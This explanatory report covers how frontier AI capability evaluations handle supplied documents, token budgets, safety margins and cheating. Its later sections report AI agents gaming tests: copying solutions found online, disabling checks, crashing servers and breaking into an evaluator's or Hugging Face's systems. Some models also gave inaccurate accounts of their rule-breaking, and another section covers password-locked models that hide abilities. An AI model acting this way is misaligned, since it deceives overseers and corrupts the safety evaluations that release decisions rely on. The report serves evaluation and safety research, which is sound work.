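# Open-book testing and safety margins in frontier AI capability evaluations

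## What a capability test supplies and what a safety margin must cover

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, for instance by guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or by breaking into a computer network on its own. Developers and government institutes run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They try to test before release because a developer cannot always undo a release. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training, anyone can keep a copy.

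Test results already affect what companies do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Safeguards are measures such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

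### From a low score to a release

A written policy usually connects the test to the decision. The evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with such policies, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists capability thresholds in nine of them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards. A typical one is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Testers cannot lawfully or safely test this directly, so they choose substitute tasks and decide what score counts as reaching the threshold.

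Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, explain how a developer can use a low score to justify releasing a model. In what they call an inability argument, the developer argues that the system cannot do the harmful thing even without safeguards. The developer first lists the easiest routes to serious harm, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. For each route, the developer picks tasks, such as finding a software flaw, and compares the model's results with a human baseline, such as a cybersecurity apprentice's performance. If the model stays below the baseline, it does not raise an amateur to the apprentice's level, and the developer may conclude that the cyber risk is acceptable.

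That conclusion depends on the test's tasks and conditions representing the real world, a requirement Goemans and colleagues include in the template. Those conditions include the resources available to the model. A real attacker has a search engine, research papers and as much computing time as they can pay for.

The same condition applies to tests with human participants. Some trials measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they already had. The organisers of these trials must decide what the group with the model and the group without it may use.

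### Open and closed books

In a closed-book test, the model has only the question and what it learned in training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of whether AI search systems really search or merely confirm what they know, removed all search and browsing tools for its closed-book runs and told the models to answer from their own knowledge. In an open-book test, the model may also use outside material, which testers can supply in four ways.

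Retrieval means searching a store of documents and adding the matching passages to the model's input. The store is fixed, so another tester can repeat the run. Live web access lets the model search and read the current internet, which changes from week to week and may contain the answers to the test. Results also depend on the search service. *LiveBrowseComp* used only one and notes that a model's apparent skill may partly reflect what that service has indexed. A tester can also put long documents, such as a whole manual, straight into the input and leave the model to find the relevant page. The tester can also supply demonstrations, which are worked examples of the task that show what a good answer looks like.

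None of this changes the model's weights. A language model produces its answer from everything in its input, so different input gives a different answer from the same weights. In-context learning is the name for doing a new task from material in the input in this way. For demonstrations, *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) writes it as drawing an answer from the distribution

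P(answer | example 1, …, example K, question),

where each example is a problem together with its solution. With K at zero, the model has the question alone. Some researchers keep the term for demonstrations, and *CL-bench* (2026) has a separate name, context learning, for taking new knowledge from supplied documents. Retrieval, web pages and long documents mostly work by adding knowledge, while demonstrations mostly convey a method or a format.

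Access to documents can change a model's score greatly. *CORTEX* (2026) tested models on the same questions under four conditions, using questions whose answers depend on two documents. On one type of question, GPT-5.4, the best model without any aid, answered 47.2% correctly unaided and 96.1% with the two right documents in its input. Having to find the documents in a pool of 6,000 was much harder. One round of searching raised scores by 0.3 to 37.6 points, depending on the model. Repeated searching raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 24.9 points and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 13.2. The label "open-book" is therefore not very informative unless the tester also states which documents were available and whether the model had to find them. *NanoKnow* (2026) similarly found that models did better with the passage from which the question had been written, which it likens to an answer booklet, than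 with ordinary text that happened to contain the answer, which it likens to a textbook.

Closed-book tests are still useful because they are cheap, repeatable, and show differences between models that good tools can hide. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) mentions this drawback of tools when explaining its own biology tests. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tests, argues instead that testers should supply tools and web search because people now use models with them. The case for closed-book tests is good for ranking models but much weaker for release decisions, which depend on what a user could achieve.

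### The clearance rule

Let M be the measured score, g the gain expected later, e the allowance for measurement error, and T the score that stands for the capability threshold. The developer may treat the model as below the threshold only if

M + g + e < T.

The safety margin, which some policies call a safety buffer, is the distance kept between a measured result and a threshold to allow for error and later gains. Under the rule, it must be larger than g + e.

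The numbers in this example are invented. A developer sets T at 60 on a test of laboratory planning. The model scores 40 closed-book and 55 with a set of published papers in its input. The developer expects a further gain of 10 points after release and, for the moment, ignores measurement error.

| Score used | Added for later gain | Added for the papers | Total | Below 60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
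| 40 (closed-book) | 10 | 0 | 50 | Yes |
| 55 (open-book) | 10 | 0 | 65 | No |
| 40 (closed-book) | 10 | 15 | 65 | No |
| 55 (open-book) | 10 | 15 | 80 | No, but the papers count twice |

The same model, tested on the same day, is cleared on the closed-book test but not on the open-book test, where it scores 15 points higher. Those 15 points reflect ability available on the day of release, not a forecast, because users can read the papers too. A developer can still use the closed-book test, but the safety margin must then be 25 points rather than 10, because it has to cover any useful aid withheld during testing.

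The opposite mistake is to supply the papers and still add the 15 points. This does not change the result in the table, where the model fails either way. But a weaker model that scores 23 closed-book and 38 open-book has a correct total of 48 and should pass. If the developer counts the papers twice, its total is 63 and it fails, so it gets safeguards it does not need or stays unreleased.

To measure directly whether the papers add 15 points to the score, a developer has to run the open-book test, and may as well then use that test's score. The developer could instead borrow the figure from an earlier model, but this is risky because models benefit by different amounts. *NanoKnow* found that smaller models gained more from a supplied passage than larger ones did, and in *CORTEX* the benefit of one search varied a hundredfold between models.

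T has to refer to the same conditions as M. Suppose human specialists scored 60 with access to a library, and a model scored 40 on a closed-book test. These scores aren't directly comparable, because only the specialists could look things up. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by an association of AI developers, lists access to outside resources among the things to settle when testers establish a human baseline.

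Measurement error alone can decide whether a model passes. If the closed-book score of 40% comes from 100 independent questions, its standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 4.9 points. Adding two standard errors raises the total from 50 to 59.8, just below the threshold. But testers usually adjust their prompts and settings until the model performs well, and they should do this on different questions from the ones that produce the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, suggests in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reserving 20 to 30% of the questions for the final score as a starting point. If that leaves 25 of the 100 questions, two standard errors come to almost 20 points, which raises the total to almost 70, and the model fails. More questions would reduce this error,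 but they wouldn't correct a score that is low because the test conditions limited the model's performance.

### Refusals and token budgets

Adjusting prompts is part of elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do through prompts, tools, added computation or further training. Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. Two other obstacles can keep M too low even when the model is given every relevant document.

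Refusals can make a capability test understate what a model can do. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, and a model that declines a question about a pathogen scores zero on it whether or not it knows the answer. Testers therefore measure ability with a helpful-only model, a version trained or configured not to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum says this is necessary because people with few resources can often get past refusals with cleverly worded prompts or a little extra training. METR's guidelines for capability elicitation (2024) class ethical refusals as "spurious" failures, which the tester should repair or even count as successes. A developer may still rely on refusals as a safeguard, but this needs separate evidence from a claim that the model lacks the ability.

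The other obstacle is the token budget, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and write during one attempt at a task. Models use tokens to reason, run commands, check results and start again after a mistake, so a small budget ends the attempt early. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran the same models at a range of budgets. About 8% of the tasks in one set of short cybersecurity problems were solved only when the budget was at least 10 million tokens. On one cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack and defence skills, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours for that range.

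*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes long attempts with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens, ten to a thousand times the usual settings. No model could hold that much text at once, so the software replaced earlier steps with a summary whenever the text grew too long.

If a model's score is still rising when it runs out of tokens, the score is a lower bound on its capability. How much a larger token budget helps depends on the task. On a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, while AISI found that extra tokens helped most where a model can check its own work, as in coding. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a tester who keeps the same budget will underestimate each new model by more and need a larger safety margin.

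### Three sources of later gain

The remaining quantity, g, is the improvement that comes after the test. It has three sources, which differ in who can address them.

The most familiar thing a safety margin must cover is better elicitation of the same model, as when users find prompts that the testers missed or build a better scaffold. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the model can do with better elicitation. Testers can shrink this gap by working harder beforehand, but they can't eliminate it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes matching the effort of a motivated bad actor, but acknowledges that further improvement is always possible and that the right amount of effort is an open question. In its elicitation guidelines, METR asked evaluators to declare that they knew of no easy way to improve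 the result dramatically, and suggested that a second team try to prove them wrong.

New tools and information can also raise what a model achieves, even if the model has not changed and the testers missed nothing. For example, someone might publish a clearer laboratory protocol or release better design software. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass the same test with tools released later. Testers cannot measure this effect in advance. The Forum suggests leaving room for better techniques or giving the result an expiry date, after which the developer tests again.

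Further training is the only one of these sources of uncertainty that the developer controls. Companies keep training models after testing them, and some test a snapshot taken before training ends. The Frontier Model Forum says methods for checking how much the final version differs from the snapshot are not yet reliable. A company can avoid most of this uncertainty by testing each update before releasing it. If it tests less often, the margin must cover any capability the model gains between tests.

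Developers often describe that interval in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms and serves as a rough scale of a model's capability. Elicitation can be measured on the same scale by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computation would give the same improvement. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research that puts this gain between five and twenty for elicitation techniques. Developers can therefore compare a better prompt with a larger training run. To get g in the units of the test, a developer who sets a margin in effective compute still has to estimate how many points that much computation would add on the laboratory-planning test.

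## Tests that give the model documents and worked examples

To measure how much a document improves a model's performance, a tester needs a subject that the model did not learn in training. Such subjects are hard to find because developers train models on much of the public internet and rarely publish a full list of the training data. One early solution was to test models on a language with almost no presence online.

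### A language from one grammar book

In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues built *Machine Translation from One Book*, a test in which a model translates between English and Kalamang using reference material in its input. Linguists documented Kalamang only recently, and language models had seen practically none of it. The available material includes a 500-page grammar, a dictionary with over 3,000 definitions and more than 3,000 sentences paired with English translations. The score, chrF, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

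*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) recounts the early results for translation into Kalamang. Tanzer and colleagues reported a model score of 45.8, using workarounds because the material did not fit into a model's input, and a linguist scored 57.0 on the same task. In 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take a million tokens of input, received the entire grammar and scored 59.1. Its higher score does not establish that it beat the linguist. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) notes that the test sets had only 50 short, easy sentences and that the linguist may have learned from them during the test.

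The size of the gain is better established. Shaw and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which scored 17.4 with no material, 44.7 with the grammar book, 56.7 with example sentences and 58.2 with both. A closed-book test would therefore have underestimated what the model could do with both by about 41 points.

The same model gained far less on Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers but little digital text. Shaw and colleagues scanned and corrected a previously undigitised 373-page Kanuri grammar, so GPT-4.1 is very unlikely to have been trained on it. On sentences built around dictionary words, the model scored 13.6 with no material, 17.7 with the grammar and a dictionary, and 19.2 with the dictionary and 2,001 example sentences. A linguist with the grammar and dictionary scored 19.3, so the low scores are probably due more to the difficulty of the sentences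 and the limits of the material than to the model. Estimating a safety margin from another task is also risky. A tester who applied the 41-point gain measured on Kalamang to Kanuri would have overestimated the gain by a factor of about seven.

### Which part of the book helped

Aycock and colleagues split the Kalamang grammar into its example sentences and its explanations, and gave each part separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used a version of the score that also accounts for word order.

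| Material in the input | Score, English to Kalamang |
|---|---|
| None | 11.0 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 |
| Examples only | 30.8 |
| Examples with word-by-word glosses, reformatted | 33.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 |

Aycock and colleagues conclude that almost all of the improvement came from the examples, which make up less than a fifth of the text. Their headline figure, a benefit of only 0.7 points from the explanations, compares the whole book with the reformatted examples. The whole book was 3.6 points better than the examples as the book prints them. The explanations alone also doubled the model's score, but they added little once the model had good examples.

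The form of the material mattered for other tasks too. When the model had to tell a correct Kalamang sentence from a scrambled one, adding a standardised list of grammatical features to the examples gave results up to 8% better than the whole book did. A tester who supplies a manual and sees little improvement may have supplied the knowledge in a form the model uses badly.

Giving the model more demonstrations did not always help. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26.6 translating into Kalamang when its input included all of the roughly 1,200 sentence pairs from the book. It scored 38.9 with a selection of those pairs, about a twentieth as much text. Adding a word list and 400 more pairs to the full set raised the score from 26.6 to 40.7. A report that a model received "over a thousand examples" therefore gives little assurance that the testers found its best performance.

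### Demonstrations in the prompt and in training

Demonstrations can also serve as training data. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, changes the weights, so the model no longer needs the examples in its input. Aycock and colleagues tried both approaches with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. A version trained to follow instructions scored 7.3 when translating into Kalamang with the 1,200 pairs in its prompt. The base version, fine-tuned on the same pairs, scored 18.5 with no examples in its prompt. Adding word-by-word glosses to the prompted examples raised the instruction-trained version's score to 20.3, so some of the apparent advantage of fine-tuning came from a poor choice of prompt. But the fine-tuned model also improved with the glosses, to 28.8. A specialised translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the pairs,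 came within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book.

The examples in the Kalamang test had to teach the model something new, but examples can also bring out an ability that a model already has and does not show. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) examined this with models trained to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, it is very hard to find a prompt that reveals the ability. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered it, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow area. Where no demonstrations existed, rewarding good answers often recovered the ability too, though less reliably.

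Developers don't normally hide abilities behind passwords, and the paper acknowledges that natural elicitation failures may differ. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a failed prompt as proof that a model lacks an ability. It matters most for open-weight models, which anyone with a copy can fine-tune. When a model is available only through a company's service, the developer can withhold fine-tuning but cannot stop users from pasting demonstrations into their prompts.

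### Benchmarks built from new documents

Grammar books cover only one kind of learning. *CL-bench*, released in February 2026 by researchers at Tencent and Fudan University, has 500 sets of documents and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Experts invented some of the material, including the legal system of a fictional country. They also altered real material, for instance by changing a scientific definition, and took the rest from specialised or very recent sources. The documents average about 10,000 tokens per task and run up to 65,000. Each set and its tasks took about 20 hours to prepare.

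Without the documents, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks, which confirms that its training alone was almost no use. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The models did worst, at 11.8%, on tasks where they had to work out a law from experimental data or reason about a simulated environment. Many failures occurred because the models ignored something in the documents.

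Both scores matter for a release decision. The closed-book score alone would miss nearly all of GPT-5.1's ability on these tasks, but GPT-5.1 still failed about three quarters of them when given everything it needed. The scores date from early 2026 and are weak evidence about newer models, which may make better use of the same documents.

Testers have had some trouble improving on simply putting all the documents into the prompt. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026) compared twelve existing methods with this approach on CL-bench and found only limited gains. Missing information was rarely the problem, since the paper traced 95.5% of the specification items it examined to the task or its documents, most of them to explicit statements.

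One possible explanation is that models can pick up a pattern from their input without being able to apply it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models largely could not use what they learned this way for a further task. Its experiments included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The paper suggests that this reasoning may offer another way to use the new knowledge. If so, a tester who supplies a document but allows few tokens for reasoning may underestimate how much the document can help.

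### Rebuilding biological AI tools from a paper

AISI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, have tested how much documents help a model in a setting much closer to the dangers that concern governments. Biological AI tools are models built for particular jobs in biology, such as designing molecules. Some developers publish a paper about their tool but keep the code and trained model private, to sell access or to prevent misuse. Under managed access, a developer decides who may use a tool and how. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends basing the level of access on the tool's risk and the type of use a person needs. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that such safeguards may fail if someone can reconstruct a private tool from public information.

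In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents, language models that write and run software, to rebuild three tools: a closed-source tool for designing molecules, which the study does not name; ProteinMPNN, a well-known protein-design tool from 2022; and RFdiffusion3, a more complex one from September 2025. For each attempt, the agent had the tool's training data, one graphics processor and 12 hours, with no internet access. It also received the abstract of the tool's paper in half of the attempts, and the full paper with its supplements in the other half. Four agents each made three attempts per condition for each tool, for a total of 72.

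The test scored how well the rebuilt tool performed a selected function, as a percentage of the original's score. A result of 100% means the two were equal on that measure. The averages for the two simpler tools were as follows.

| Agent | Closed-source tool: abstract | Closed-source tool: full paper | ProteinMPNN: abstract | ProteinMPNN: full paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.6% | 100.7% | 101.0% | 109.5% |
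| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.8% | 99.5% | 82.1% | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 100.7% | 99.2% | 87.1% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100.5% | 99.9% | 67.9% | 76.7% |

Given only the abstract, every agent matched the closed-source tool or came within a percentage point of it. However, the measure was an easy one that recorded only whether a tool produced valid molecules, not whether they would have any biological effect. Scores above 100% also don't mean that the agents built better tools, because the agents knew which measure would count and worked to raise it, while the original developers had other aims as well.

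None of the agents clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% by returning known structures from a lookup table, which the researchers counted as a failure to do the task. Claude Opus 5's best attempt reached 60.0%, but its output was much less varied than the original's. The time limit may partly explain why no agent clearly succeeded, since the original training code scored zero when the researchers ran it for 12 hours on the same hardware.

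The full paper raised the average for ProteinMPNN from 84.5% to 92.2%. Suppose a developer's policy set a threshold at 90%. The averages for GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 would both fall below it with the abstract and above it with the paper. A test that supplied only the abstract would need an extra margin of 8.4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.9 for Kimi K3. These figures are rough because there were only three attempts per condition, and Kimi K3's attempts with the paper ranged from 80.9% to 97.7%.

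Providing a paper that a model has never seen could help more than it did in this study. ProteinMPNN has been public for years, and an automated check of the agents' transcripts found clear or possible signs of remembered details in 17 of the 24 attempts to rebuild it. If an agent had already learned the paper in training, withholding it would have made little difference. Muthupandiyan and colleagues could not determine how much memory contributed. Every condition also included some description of the tool, so the study's lower scores are not closed-book scores.

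Some of the results probably understate what the models could do. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused the task, so the researchers used the strongest models that would attempt it. In a separate three-hour comparison of scaffolds, Kimi K3 scored 71.9% on ProteinMPNN with the paper under the study's standard scaffold and zero under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, probably because it had trouble calling the tools. The scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol changed by at most 1.6 points between the two scaffolds.

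On managed access, the study concludes that withholding a tool's code does not by itself ensure control over what the tool can do. Cost is unlikely to stop anyone, since an attempt to rebuild even the most complex tool cost about $31 on average. An abstract that Muthupandiyan and colleagues posted on AISI's website warns that rebuilding could "invalidate" managed access, while the paper says "weaken". The paper's wording fits the evidence better, because the agents rebuilt only selected functions of two fairly simple tools, and the researchers gave them the training data. Rebuilding a tool would be harder if its developer also kept the data private. The study did not test this, and it recommends further work on controlling access to data for this reason.

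### METR's rule on missing knowledge

When a model fails a task because it lacks a piece of information, the tester has to decide whether to supply it and rerun the task. Under METR's elicitation guidelines, the failure is "spurious" if the missing fact would be useful in general, such as today's date or how the model's tools work. It counts as spurious because the tester could prevent it by putting the same text into every prompt, and the tester should fix it as they would a refusal. If the missing fact or hint is specific to a particular task, the failure is "real". The tester may work on real failures in the practice tasks but must leave them uncorrected in the final test.

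A model may fail to plan work with a laboratory instrument because it does not know the instrument's settings. Under the rule, this failure is real because no single passage of text would fix it and all the others in the test. But anyone who owns the instrument probably has the manual and can quickly paste it into the prompt, so the failure would be a poor guide to what that person could achieve with the model.

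There are still good reasons for the rule. A hint can do the task for the model. When the AISI researchers ran the original ProteinMPNN code for 12 hours without an agent, they got 89% of the published performance. An agent that received the code could have done the same, and its score would have shown only that it could run a program. Testers also know the answers, so they can choose the right document, which a novice may not know exists. If testers could add a hint after each failure, they could turn almost any failure into a success, and two teams testing the same model would get very different results.

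These objections apply to hints given after the tester has seen the model fail, and have less force against documents that a user would have had from the start. METR called its guidelines informed guesses and wrote them with a model's general ability to act on its own in mind. A model acting alone has no helper to paste in a manual, but a person who wants to misuse a model can paste one in.

The rule also makes the result depend on which other tasks are in the test. If every task is a Kalamang sentence, the grammar book helps with all of them, so failing without it is spurious and the tester should supply the book. If the same sentences are part of a test covering a hundred languages, the book helps with only a few tasks, so the failure counts as real, even though the model and its user are the same. On CL-bench, where each set of documents serves about four tasks, nearly all the failures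 without documents would count as real, and the score of less than 1% would stand.

Longer inputs have blurred the distinction further. The Kanuri grammar took up more than 300,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1 could read all of it at once. A tester can therefore put a large collection of documents into every prompt, including many that would once have counted as hints for a single task.

METR's guidelines could be read differently. They treat a missing "necessary resource" as a fault in the task that testers should always fix. They also recommend giving agents browsing tools, and allow testers to correct an agent that guesses when it should have looked something up. An agent that can search may find the manual on its own, so the rule causes the most trouble in tests without web access.

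A better dividing line would be whether the user could plausibly obtain a document without already knowing the answer. Testers could collect such documents before the final test, make them all available for every task, and accept any remaining failures as results. This would keep the main advantage of METR's rule, since nobody could add a hint after seeing the model fail. For the closed-source tool in the AISI study, the collection would include the published paper but not the private code.

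## When web access lets a model find the answers

An agent that can search the web for a manual can also look up the answers to the test. Many tests reuse puzzles, exam questions or software bugs that people have already solved and written about. An agent may download a published solution, find a copy of the test with its answer key, or read a later version of the code it is supposed to fix. Its score then counts problems it did not solve itself, so M, the measured score in the clearance rule, overstates how well the model could do on new problems.

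Answers memorised in training have a similar effect, but testers can avoid this problem by using tasks newer than the model. Newer tasks don't protect an online test, because the agent can find answers that people posted after its training ended.

### CAISI's search of its own transcripts

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's testing centre for AI and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In December 2025 Hamin and Edelman published *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI's review of its past tests. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the testers built it. CAISI's *Background* to the review explains that whether something counts as cheating depends on the evaluator's intent. A model can therefore cheat without breaking a stated rule, and calling this cheating does not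 imply that the model meant to deceive.

CAISI used language models to review its transcripts, which record everything an agent wrote and did. It deliberately had the early reviewers flag too much, for example every internet search. Staff then checked the flagged cases and refined the instructions. Giving the reviewers the intended solution to each task made them more reliable, and CAISI combined the verdicts of several reviewers. People confirmed every successful case in the results below, but the reviewers may have missed others, so the rates are lower bounds.

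| Test | What the models did | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | Read newer code that contained the repair | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check so that the tests would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (attacking known software flaws) | Crashed the server without using the specified flaw | 4.8% |

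CAISI uses "solution contamination" for cases where a model finds information that reveals the solution, and "grader gaming" for cases where a model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task. Web access mainly causes solution contamination, but this can also happen offline if testers leave a solution where the model can find it. CAISI once left a Cybench answer in a configuration file, and agents found it.

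Cybench's puzzles come from past competitions in which human hackers searched for a secret string called a flag. Competitors often publish write-ups afterwards. CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a puzzle by finding a write-up online, and one in which its predecessor o3 did. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a later version of the software it was repairing. CAISI had given agents internet access so that they could install software packages. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none guessed correctly.

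Cheating this rare would barely change a score. But the two models that found flags online were among the newest and most capable that CAISI reviewed, which suggested the problem could grow.

### Newer models with search tools

Later results on the same benchmark were very different. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security firm Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 Cybench puzzles of medium difficulty. They gave each agent ready-made tools for searching and reading the web, whereas CAISI's agents had used general programming tools to get online.

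Each model tried every puzzle three times, once under each set of instructions. The baseline instructions did not mention cheating. The standard version prohibited searching online for the flag or solution, or reading the flag from the test's own files. The severe version listed the forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure.

| Instructions | Puzzles passed | Passed with no sign of cheating |
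|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Standard | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 36.6% | 34.4% |

The baseline pass rate of 41.5% overstates what the models could solve themselves, but the adjusted rate of 26.1% probably understates it. Kouremetis and colleagues excluded any pass in which the agent had searched for a solution, even if the search found nothing useful. When a model did copy an answer, the result doesn't show whether it could have solved the puzzle without it.

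Claude Opus 4.8's results show how large this second error can be. Under the baseline instructions it passed 19 puzzles, only 8 of them without signs of cheating. Under the standard instructions, which told it not to look for answers, it passed 20, all cleanly. If a policy set its threshold at half the puzzles, a tester who discarded the suspect baseline passes would record 35% and clear the model, although it could solve 87% under the standard instructions. The difference is too large to be chance, since Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four puzzles. However, Opus 4.8 solved only 14 under the severe instructions, and some of its clean passes may come from write-ups it had learned in training.

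Kouremetis and colleagues contrast their finding that 37.1% of baseline passes involved cheating with CAISI's 0.3%. The denominators differ, because CAISI counted successful cheating as a share of all transcripts. As a share of all attempts, the newer figure is 15.4%, still far higher. Newer models, better search tools and a broader definition of cheating are more plausible reasons for the gap than differences in prompting. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other testers' prompts may already discourage cheating, but this is unlikely to explain CAISI's lower figure, because CAISI acknowledges that its earlier Cybench prompts did not tell models to avoid online walkthroughs.

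Even under the severe instructions, eight models had at least one pass that involved cheating. Attempts to search the web for solutions fell from 161 to 25, but attempts to get answers from the test's own computer rose from 15 to 20.

### AISI's test of five models

In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating had cheated. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which models had to find flags in simulated computer systems while obeying rules on what they could attack and how. AISI did not prompt any of the models to cheat. An automated monitor read each model's reasoning and actions and marked attempts to break the rules. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used cases that staff had found by hand to estimate how many attempts it missed.

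AISI ran each model 475 times, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The rates below come from AISI's charts, as reported in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
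| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Even if the runs were independent, two standard errors would be about three points for GPT-5.4, so the order of the three OpenAI models means little. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks how developers train their models matters more.

The rates count attempts, whether or not they worked, so they do not show how much cheating would have raised the scores. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes and knows of no successful cheating in them. Models commonly tried to cheat by methods such as searching the web for solutions, attacking systems outside the task and probing the evaluation software for answers. In one case AISI had accidentally set up an impossible task, and a model's attempts to reach AISI's own evaluation systems set off a security alert.

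AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not always acknowledge their attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some described the action accurately but said the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding.

The models' written reasoning was not a dependable guide either, so testers have to examine what a model did. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cheating cases, because the model determines when to reason in writing. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning contained no sign of an unauthorised action.

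Cheating can also make a capability estimate almost useless. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a human would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. No ordinary allowance for measurement error would cover a 25-fold difference. METR (2026) instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

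### How much scores fall when testers block the answers

To measure how many points a model gained by finding answers, rather than just how often it found them, testers can rerun the same questions without access to the answers. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) did this with three Perplexity search agents in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. Their main example was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. On about 3% of the questions, the agents found copies of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets.

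When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. That lowers the score on the whole exam by at most about half a point. CAISI's review cites the 15% without saying that it applies only to the affected questions, which makes the effect sound much larger. Half a point could still change the order of closely matched models, but it would rarely affect whether a model stays below a capability threshold.

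Blocking one site also leaves copies on others. Han and colleagues therefore ran a separate test that limited searches to pages published before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam fell further, most visibly for the agent that did the longest research, but stayed well above scores without search. Much of the benefit of searching therefore came from material that predated the exam. The later pages may have contained leaked answers or new, useful information, and the date filter cannot separate the two. The filter also depends on publication dates, which some pages lack.

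In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined six sets of medical questions. Exam-preparation sites and forums had copied many of these questions. The main agent they tested found explicit answers to almost a quarter of the questions in one set, MedMCQA. They report that contamination raised scores by up to 4%, and most on a set of 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

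That figure matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those where the search results showed no trace of the benchmark (20.8%). But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149, which could add about two points at most. The rest of the difference may be because the two groups of questions were not equally hard, although Wang and colleagues assume they were. On MedMCQA, the agent scored higher on questions with no trace of the benchmark than on the full set. Blocking the answers and running the questions again, as Han and colleagues did, is a better way to measure the effect.

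Frequent leaks do not always raise a score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical test, MedQA. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without it, so the leaks could add very little. Leaks matter most on hard tests, where a model would otherwise fail.

A model still has an incentive to look for the answers after they are removed from public websites. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that the agents' main motive was to learn how they were scored.

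### Answer keys and ordinary research

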